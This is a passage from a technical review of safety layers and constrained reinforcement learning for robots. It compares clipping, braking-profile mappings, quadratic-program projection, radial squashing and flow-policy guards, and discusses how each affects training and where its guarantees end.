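The first column gives the range over three simulators and shows how the constraint helped during the search. While the algorithm was still trying poor settings, the drone with the tunnel flew slowly or awkwardly but hardly ever crashed, whereas the older controller crashed in 30% to 47% of the runs. The tunnel barely increased lap time, and the drone reached more than 80 km/h. The researchers could also change the tunnel's width in test runs without retuning the controller, which is the kind of adjustment operators need.

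The 100% success rate comes from ten real flights of three laps each. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about a quarter per flight. Krinner and colleagues prove that their controller always satisfies its constraints, but the version they flew enforced them less strictly than the one in the proof. Near the edge of the tunnel, a small error in the model can put the drone outside, leaving the planner with no permitted solution. They therefore replaced the tunnel's hard boundary with a steep penalty, but kept the thrust limits as hard constraints. Poor settings can also keep the planner from finding a solution in time, so they subtracted a large penalty from the tuning score for such failures.

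### When the search sets the speed limit

Wheeled robots often use a simpler planner called the dynamic window approach. At each step, it lists the speeds that the robot can reach within its acceleration limit, discards those above the maximum speed, simulates the robot's motion at each remaining speed for a few seconds ahead, and picks the speed with the best score. *D3DWA* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the weights in that score and how far ahead the planner looks, but keeps the maximum speed fixed at 0.4 m/s and the maximum acceleration at 2.0 m/s². The planner makes ten decisions a second, so a robot moving at 0.3 m/s can choose only speeds from 0.1 to 0.4 m/s, whatever weights the network outputs.

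Other projects let the network choose the maximum speed too. Engineers usually copy this number from the robot's manual, according to the *ROS Navigation Tuning Guide* (2017). *APPLR* (Xu, Dhamankar and colleagues, 2020) trained a policy to set the maximum speed every two seconds, together with the maximum turning speed and six other parameters. The reward favoured reaching the goal quickly and keeping away from obstacles. In 50 simulated environments not used in training, the policy cut the average crossing time from 13.03 to 12.25 seconds.

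*Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Planner Parameter Tuning* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger gain with a different planner. Adjusting the planner's parameters, including both maximum speeds, once a second raised the success rate from 70% to 84% and halved the completion time. Adding a learned controller and a second round of training raised the success rate to 98%. *APPLV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the small tuning network with a vision-language model, which processes images and text. The model predicts speed limits and other parameters for four kinds of planner from an overhead picture of the robot's surroundings.

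The planner only partly ensures a safe speed, although these projects present it as the part that keeps the robot safe. It keeps the robot within the maximum speed it receives, but a network now sets that maximum, and the network's reward is higher for arriving sooner. The limit that holds by construction is the top of the range from which the network can choose. If a warehouse allows 1.0 m/s, an engineer has to cap that range at 1.0 m/s. The network can then slow the robot down in a narrow passage but cannot set a speed above the site's limit.

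The cap must also apply to the final command. The learned controller developed by Lu, Wei and colleagues corrects tracking errors by adding a velocity to the planner's. If the planner outputs its maximum of 1.0 m/s and the correction adds 0.1 m/s, the robot receives a command of 1.1 m/s unless other code limits the sum.

Maximum acceleration is not among the parameters listed for the two earlier projects. Tuning it would raise the same problem, because a higher value lets the robot reach more speeds at each step and probably shortens the trip.

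### The number of runs a search needs

Simulation makes a long search practical. Romero and colleagues ran 960 flights, in 30 rounds of 16 in a simple simulator and another 30 rounds in the accurate one. At the speeds they report, this takes about two hours, while the expert had spent several weeks tuning by hand. Krinner and colleagues allowed 600 runs for each controller. With the older controller, about 180 to 280 of those runs ended in a collision, which would be unacceptable with real drones. Xu and colleagues needed 5 million samples and about six hours on 500 processors, because their policy had to learn a different response to each situation instead of one set of values.

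On real hardware, FORGE's rule needed only two or three attempts per buckle, because it only checks whether the buckle has closed. Checking that the policy obeys the chosen threshold takes far longer. To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 independent runs without a violation. If the search then changes the threshold, those runs don't show that the policy obeys the new one, because a policy that complies at 17.5 N may not comply at 12.5 N.

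When fixed code enforces the limit, the tester does not have to repeat this check of the command after each change. For example, an engineer could retune the insertion policy from *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* without rechecking its gain range, but would have to measure the contact forces again each time.

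## Limits enforced between the policy and the motors

An execution layer converts each of the policy's outputs into a permitted command. The limits are numbers in the layer's code, so an engineer can change them without retraining the policy. The simplest layer clips any value that exceeds a limit. With a speed limit of 1.0 rad/s, for example, it reduces an output of 1.3 rad/s to 1.0 rad/s, whether or not the network has been trained.

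Clipping is enough when the limits cover only the position and speed of the command, because a command to hold still is then always allowed. Under a limit on acceleration or jerk, the command can't always stop immediately. As the braking example showed, a command can satisfy the limits now and still make a later violation unavoidable, so the layer has to check beyond the next step.

### Accelerations that leave a way out

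The method of Kiemel and Kröger allows only accelerations after which the joint can still stay within all its limits. At each decision, the layer computes the lowest and highest such acceleration for each joint, a_low and a_high. The policy outputs a number m between −1 and 1, and the layer maps it linearly onto this range:

a_next = a_low + (1 + m)/2 · (a_high − a_low)

An output of −1 selects the lowest safe acceleration, 1 the highest, and 0 the midpoint. The commanded acceleration then changes linearly from its current value to a_next, which it reaches at the next decision.

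To find a_high, the layer calculates the highest acceleration that each of the four limits would allow on its own, and takes the smallest. The jerk limit allows the current acceleration plus j_max · Δt, where Δt is the time between decisions. The acceleration limit allows a_max. For the speed limit, Kiemel solves an equation that, in the usual case, amounts to

(a + a_next)/2 · Δt + a_next²/(2J) = v_max − v

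where a and v are the current acceleration and velocity and J is the size of the jerk limit. The first term is the speed gained before the next decision. The second is the speed gained afterwards, while the joint reduces its acceleration to zero as fast as the jerk limit permits. A separate formula covers a joint that would reach its maximum speed before the next decision.

Suppose a joint moves at 0.98 rad/s and accelerates at 0.8 rad/s². Its speed limit is 1.0 rad/s, its jerk limit is 20 rad/s³, and the policy makes 50 decisions a second. The jerk limit allows the next acceleration to lie between 0.4 and 1.2 rad/s², but the speed limit allows at most 0.52. If the joint is far from its position limits, the safe range is therefore 0.40 to 0.52 rad/s². Even an output of 1, which selects the top of this range, reduces the acceleration, and the speed then peaks at exactly 1.0 rad/s. The next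 decision then has only one allowed acceleration, about 0.12 rad/s², so the network's output has no effect.

### The braking profile for a position limit

The position limit takes more work, because the joint has to stop before the end of its range. The highest safe acceleration is the one that brings the joint to the end of its range at zero velocity:

v + ∫ a(t) dt = 0

p + v·T + ∫∫ a(t) dt dt = p_max

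Here p is the current position, T is the time at which the joint arrives, and the integrals run from now until T. To solve these equations, the layer needs to know how the joint will brake. Kiemel and Kröger build the braking profile in four steps:

1. Assume that the acceleration falls at the jerk limit until it reaches its minimum, a_min, and stays there. Calculate when it reaches a_min, and round this time up to the next decision.
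2. Using the rounded time, calculate when the joint reaches the end of its range, and round that time up as well.
3. Add a final phase in which the braking eases off at the jerk limit. Calculate when this phase should begin, and move that time to a decision too.
4. With all the switching times fixed, solve for the acceleration at the next decision.

The rounding is necessary because the policy can change its action only at a decision. The profile in step 2 alone would keep the joint within its range, but the motion would oscillate near the limit. The last two steps prevent this oscillation. The layer mirrors the calculation for a_low, taking the largest of the four values.

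Kiemel explains why a legal continuation always exists. From the current state, the layer can construct an upper trajectory, which accelerates as much as the limits allow before braking, and a lower one, which does the opposite. Both stay legal until the joint stops. Any fixed blend of the two is also legal, because its position, velocity, acceleration and jerk always lie between theirs. A policy output of 0.5, for example, selects a blend 75% of the way from the lower trajectory to the upper one. At the next decision, the joint could continue with that blend, so at least one legal option remains. The layer then constructs two new trajectories, and the policy selects a blend of those.

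### Zero violations at two decision rates

Kiemel and Kröger tested the layer on the simulated seven-joint arm that had exceeded its limits in up to half of all episodes under penalty-trained policies. With the layer, none of 1,000 episodes at either decision rate contained a violation. The highest position and speed were both 100% of their limits.

| Decisions per second | Violation rate | Average speed, random outputs | Average speed, trained policy | Average speed, ideal policy | Training episodes needed |
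|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0.0% | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 48,900 |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 107,250 |

Speeds are fractions of the limit. The trained policies came close to the ideal because the layer did not change the reward, so they received no penalty for working near a limit.

The 1,000 episodes are mainly a check that the code is correct. The guarantee comes from the argument about blended trajectories, which applies to every output the network could produce, including the random outputs at the start of training.

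The engineer can choose the decision rate to suit the task. When the same arm had to keep a ball in place on a plate while following a path, the success rate was 99.4% at 20 decisions a second and 0.5% at 240. The low-level controller smooths out rapid changes in the commands, and the ball responds slowly, so it is harder for the policy to learn which output had which effect at the higher rate. Computing the safe range takes about 0.11 milliseconds per joint, or 0.8 milliseconds for seven joints, which fits within the 4.2 milliseconds available at 240 decisions a second.

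### Torque limits and collisions

The formulas treat each joint separately, but torque limits and collisions depend on how all the joints move together. Kiemel's thesis adds a second check for these. Before the robot carries out an action, a physics simulator runs that action followed by a braking manoeuvre that stops every joint. The robot carries out the action only if the simulation contains no violation. Otherwise, it starts to brake using the manoeuvre that the simulator checked at the previous decision, so it always has a tested way to stop.

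This check is guaranteed to prevent torque violations, collisions between parts of the robot and collisions with fixed obstacles if the simulation matches reality and runs until the robot stands still, and if the robot starts in a state from which it can brake safely. Standing still must also be safe, so the guarantee does not cover robots that could lose their balance.

A moving obstacle can hit a stationary arm, so braking does not always prevent a collision. Kiemel therefore trains a second policy to avoid collisions and a network to estimate when the robot should switch to it. This reduces collisions but does not guarantee that none occur, because the obstacle may move unpredictably and the network's risk estimate may be wrong.

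### Projection onto the permitted commands

A more general kind of layer replaces each request with the nearest permitted command. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, do this by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints:

minimise ½‖x − a‖² subject to Gx ≤ h

Here a is the action the policy outputs, x is the command sent to the robot, and each row of G and h represents one limit. On the six-joint arm, an action is a change in joint positions, so a speed limit becomes a limit on the size of that change. Torque limits fit the same form because, over one time step, the equations of motion make torque a linear function of the change in position.

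Suppose the policy outputs speeds of 1.4 and 0.6 rad/s for two joints. Each joint can move at up to 1.0 rad/s, and the two speeds can total at most 1.5 rad/s. Clipping each speed separately gives 1.0 and 0.6, which breaks the combined limit. The quadratic program gives 1.0 and 0.5. Scaling both speeds down by the same factor, as on the Piper arm, gives 1.0 and 0.43.

The weakness of this approach is that the program covers only the current step. Suppose a joint moves at 1.0 rad/s and is 0.03 rad from the end of its range, with an acceleration limit of 10 rad/s² and 50 decisions a second. If it keeps its speed, it moves 0.02 rad, which breaks no limit, so the layer permits it. At the next step, the joint is only 0.01 rad from the end, but even at full braking it would move 0.016 rad, so the program has no solution. Kiemel and Kröger object to OptLayer for this reason and consider a one-step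 check insufficient for fast motions.

Some constraints take effect before the robot reaches a limit. OptLayer's collision constraint restricts how fast the robot may approach an obstacle. The permitted speed falls in proportion to the distance left before the robot reaches a set safety distance from the obstacle, where it becomes zero. This works only if the joints can slow down as quickly as the constraint requires.

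Projection worked well within these limits. Pham and colleagues had the arm reach for a target without hitting an obstacle, subject to 36 joint constraints and 20 collision constraints. The arm never collided in 7,000 simulated training episodes with the projection layer. They then trained a real arm from scratch to reach past a cake, and it did not touch the cake in six hours of training. The joint steps lasted 0.1 seconds and the goal was to reach a point, so the task did not push the arm towards its speed limits as Kiemel and Kröger's task does.

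### Moving along the boundary

Some controllers turn the policy's output into motion along the boundary of the permitted region, instead of pulling a request outside the region back to the boundary. At the boundary, they remove the outward part of the requested velocity and keep the part that runs along the surface, so in continuous time the robot never leaves the region.

In discrete time, a robot moving along a curved boundary drifts across it, because each step follows a straight line. Suppose a gripper must stay inside a circle of radius 0.5 m and moves along its edge at 1 m/s. At 20 decisions a second, each step is 5 cm long and takes the gripper about 2.5 mm further out. After one second without correction, the gripper is 4.8 cm outside the circle. At 240 decisions a second, it is about 4 mm outside after the same time. A term that pushes the robot back towards the boundary reduces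 the error, but a hard limit also needs a margin at least as large as the remaining drift.

### Jerk-limited trajectory generators

Industrial robots have long used software that computes the fastest motion to a target within limits on velocity, acceleration and jerk. Kiemel and Kröger compared their layer with Reflexxes, a library of this kind. They gave Reflexxes the end of a joint's range as the target and used the acceleration it returned as the highest safe value. At 300 decisions a second, the two methods produced almost identical motions. At 10 decisions a second, the joint controlled with Reflexxes exceeded its position and speed limits, and at 4 it reached neither. Reflexxes computes motions in which the acceleration can change at any instant, so braking may have to begin between two decisions.

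An engineer can avoid this problem by running the generator in its own fast loop and having the policy set only the target. This may make learning harder. Kiemel points out that the time needed to reach a target varies, and that a small change in the target can produce a very different motion. The linear mapping keeps the change in motion small when the policy's output changes only slightly.

### What a layer does to training

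A layer that enforces the limit can make the task harder to learn. If the layer clips velocity at 1.0 rad/s, requests for 1.3 and 1.9 rad/s produce the same command and the same result. Algorithms such as SAC and TD3 improve the policy by estimating how a small change in the action would change the future reward. If that estimate accounts for the clipping, its gradient is zero beyond the limit. PPO does not need a gradient through the layer, but because both requests have the same result, its updates do not consistently favor either one. The requests can therefore drift so far beyond the limit that random variation rarely brings them back.

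The training data can also misrepresent what happened. If the policy requests 1.9 and the robot moves at 1.0, the algorithm could store either number. Pham and colleagues compared the options, using an algorithm closely related to PPO:

| Command the robot carried out | Action used for learning | Episodes to reach an average reward of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw request | Raw request | 5,350 |
| Projected command | Raw request | 4,950 |
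| Projected command | Projected command | Not reached in 7,000 |
| Projected command | Both, with a penalty on illegal requests | 3,250 |

Learning only from the projected commands failed. PPO and similar algorithms adjust the probability of actions that the policy produced, and early in training the policy may be very unlikely to produce the projected command. Storing the raw request treats the layer as part of the robot, so the policy learns the effect of a request for 1.9, which is enough to learn the task. The layer already enforces the limits, so the penalty in the last row only encourages the policy to keep its requests in the range where they have an effect.

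A broader comparison supports treating the layer as part of the environment. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) tests 13 variants of TD3 and SAC on four simulated robots, with limits on quantities such as the combined power of the motors. Every variant enforced the limits, so the benchmark measured how well each one learned. On a two-legged walker with two combined limits, TD3 earned an average reward of 856 when it estimated the value of projected commands but updated the policy as if no projection existed. It earned 3,959 when it used the raw requests throughout, and 4,102 with an added penalty on illegal requests.

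The more elaborate alternatives brought little benefit. Some methods pass gradients through the quadratic program, but this was so slow that Kasaura and colleagues could not run them at the normal batch size on three of the four robots. They recommended SAC with raw requests as a starting point. They also tested a faster mapping, radial squashing, which compresses all requests into the permitted region instead of cutting them off. With a limit of 1, it turns requests of 0.5, 1 and 2 into about 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96. Different requests in the same direction always give different commands, so the gradient never vanishes, although it becomes very small for large requests.

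Kiemel and Kröger's mapping has a similar advantage, because different outputs produce different accelerations unless the safe range has shrunk to a single value. However, the same output produces different accelerations in different states, so the policy receives the position, velocity and acceleration of every joint, which together determine the safe range.

### Separate rate limits for each joint

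Radial squashing works poorly when the joints have very different limits. On the Unitree H1 humanoid, a hip joint can change its position command about 2.2 times as fast as an ankle joint. If all joints share one radius, it has to suit the slowest. Liao, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, give each joint its own radius. Their method, DD-SRad, computes the next position command as

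p_next = p_prev + R · u/√(1 + u²)

where p_prev is the previous command and u is the network's output, which can be any number. R is the joint's rate limit or the distance to the end of its range in the direction of movement, whichever is smaller. The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so the command can't break either limit. Suppose a joint may move 0.04 rad per step and is 0.02 rad from its upper end. An output of 1 moves it up by 0.014 rad, and an output of −1 moves it down by 0.028 rad.

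The method limits the position and speed of the command, but not acceleration or jerk. Holding the previous command therefore always satisfies the limits, so the method needs no braking profile.

The paper's formula implies that a shared radius covers only about 1/2,500 of the volume of permitted commands for a simulated four-legged ant with rate limits of 0.2 on four joints and 0.5 on the other four. Liao and colleagues tested DD-SRad on four simulated robots with SAC and TD3. Under tight limits, it had no violations and the highest average reward in all eight comparisons. Some of these leads were smaller than the variation between training runs. On the half-cheetah with SAC, for instance, DD-SRad averaged 4,290 (standard deviation 682), while a version with a different squashing curve averaged 4,205 (standard deviation 231).

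Two simulated humanoids were then trained with rate limits from the manufacturer's specifications. All the methods in the table kept every command within its limits, so the differences in their results come from what the policies learned.

| Method | H1 falls, rough ground | H1 speed error | G1 falls, flat ground | G1 speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-SRad | 48.7% | 0.459 m/s | 0.3% | 0.138 m/s |
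| Same radii, different squashing curve | 58.7% | 0.462 m/s | 2.2% | 0.207 m/s |
| Clipping, included in value estimates | 70.2% | 0.385 m/s | 5.7% | 0.224 m/s |
| Clipping, ignored in value estimates | 88.0% | 0.465 m/s | 0.0% | 0.139 m/s |
| One radius for all joints | 100% | 0.624 m/s | 91.0% | 0.360 m/s |

The choice of layer made a large difference on rough ground, but plain clipping did as well as DD-SRad on flat ground, even though the training algorithm did not account for the clipping. A more complicated mapping may therefore add little on an easy task. Even with the best method, the H1 fell in almost half of its episodes, although every command obeyed its rate limit.

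The advantage may also be smaller with PPO. Liao and colleagues note that the limits would still hold, but that PPO scores each action as a whole, which gives less precise information about how each joint should change.

### Limits inside policies trained on demonstrations

An execution layer doesn't depend on how the network learned. *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to flow-matching policies, which don't necessarily involve reinforcement learning and in this study learn from recorded demonstrations. Such a policy turns random numbers into a sequence of future joint positions through a series of small updates.

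The ActSafeGuard layer checks each update before applying it and shortens any update that would cross a limit so that it ends exactly on the boundary. For example, if an update would cross the nearest limit after 60% of its length, the layer multiplies the whole update by 0.6. If the permitted region is convex and contains the initial random numbers, the result of every update also lies inside it.

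The limits covered the position of each arm joint and its change per control step. Ma and colleagues took these limits from the smallest and largest values in the training demonstrations, so every demonstration complied. On average over four simulated two-armed tasks, a trained policy called π0.5 stayed within both kinds of limit in only 48% of steps without the layer, and one called Fast-WAM did so in 20%. With the layer, both policies stayed within the limits in 100% of steps.

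| Policy | Task success without a layer | With clipping afterwards | With projection | With ActSafeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75.25% | 76.75% | 76.25% | 81.50% |
| Fast-WAM | 83.25% | 81.75% | 75.50% | 83.00% |

The layer was active during both training and use. In one test, Ma and colleagues kept the layer but made the training algorithm treat the scaling factor as a constant. Success at placing a shoe fell from 98% to 3%, although every step still complied with the limits. The same policy trained without the layer, and clipped only afterwards, succeeded 90% of the time. A likely reason for the drop is that the algorithm responded to a shortened update by producing a longer one, which the layer then shortened even more. On another task, with only position limits, the same change reduced success from 97% to 95%.

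On a real two-armed robot, the policy with the layer succeeded in all five attempts at each of two tasks and stayed within its limits. The policy without the layer succeeded in all five attempts at one task and four of five at the other, and it crossed a boundary while guiding a ball along a track. Five attempts per task are too few to compare success rates.

### Where the guarantee ends

A safety layer guarantees only the limits that someone has set. In ActSafeGuard's shoe task, the demonstration data produced a limit of 3.98 rad per control step for one joint, which is more than half a turn. A policy can stay within that limit at every step and still move the joint dangerously fast. Limits from a robot's specification or a risk assessment are better justified than limits taken from the extremes of a dataset.

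**Tracking.** The guarantee covers only the commanded motion, which the joint follows with some delay and error. Kiemel and Kröger's commands reached exactly 100% of the speed limit, so a joint that overshot such a command by 3% would have exceeded the limit by 3%. An engineer can measure the largest overshoot and lower the layer's limit to match.

Differences between simulation and reality can also reduce task success. Kiemel trained a policy to adjust preset motions so that a ball stayed on a plate. It succeeded in 98.6% of simulated runs but in 82% of 50 runs on a real arm. The same layer constrained the commands in both cases but could not correct for differences between how the real and simulated balls rolled.

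Enforcing position, speed, acceleration and jerk limits on a command takes only arithmetic, but torque and collision limits also require a model of the robot and its surroundings, which can be wrong. Suppose a layer permits an acceleration of 10 rad/s² because the modelled joint inertia is 1 kg·m² and the motor can supply 10 N·m. If the robot picks up a load that raises the inertia to 1.5 kg·m², the same acceleration requires 15 N·m, which is more than the motor can supply. Obstacle positions can also be wrong when they come from a camera.

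Each method guarantees only that a legal state leads to another legal state, so the starting state must be legal. A joint may be outside its limits if someone restarts the controller while the arm is moving, or if an operator tightens a limit. For example, if a joint moves at 0.9 rad/s and the operator lowers its limit from 1.0 to 0.6 rad/s, no permitted acceleration can bring it within the new limit at once. With a jerk limit of 20 rad/s³, slowing down smoothly takes at least about a quarter of a second. The layer therefore needs a rule for lowering limits gradually, and the operator should treat the new limit as valid only once the joint has reached it.

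**Contact.** A layer can limit something that produces force between the robot and an object, though none described here commands that force directly. In He and Deng's peg simulation, for example, a layer that capped the gap between the target and measured positions at 1 mm would cap the steady push at about 6 N for a gain of 1,500. It would not cap the force of the first impact, and in *FORGE-plus* the contact force overshot even a capped force command.
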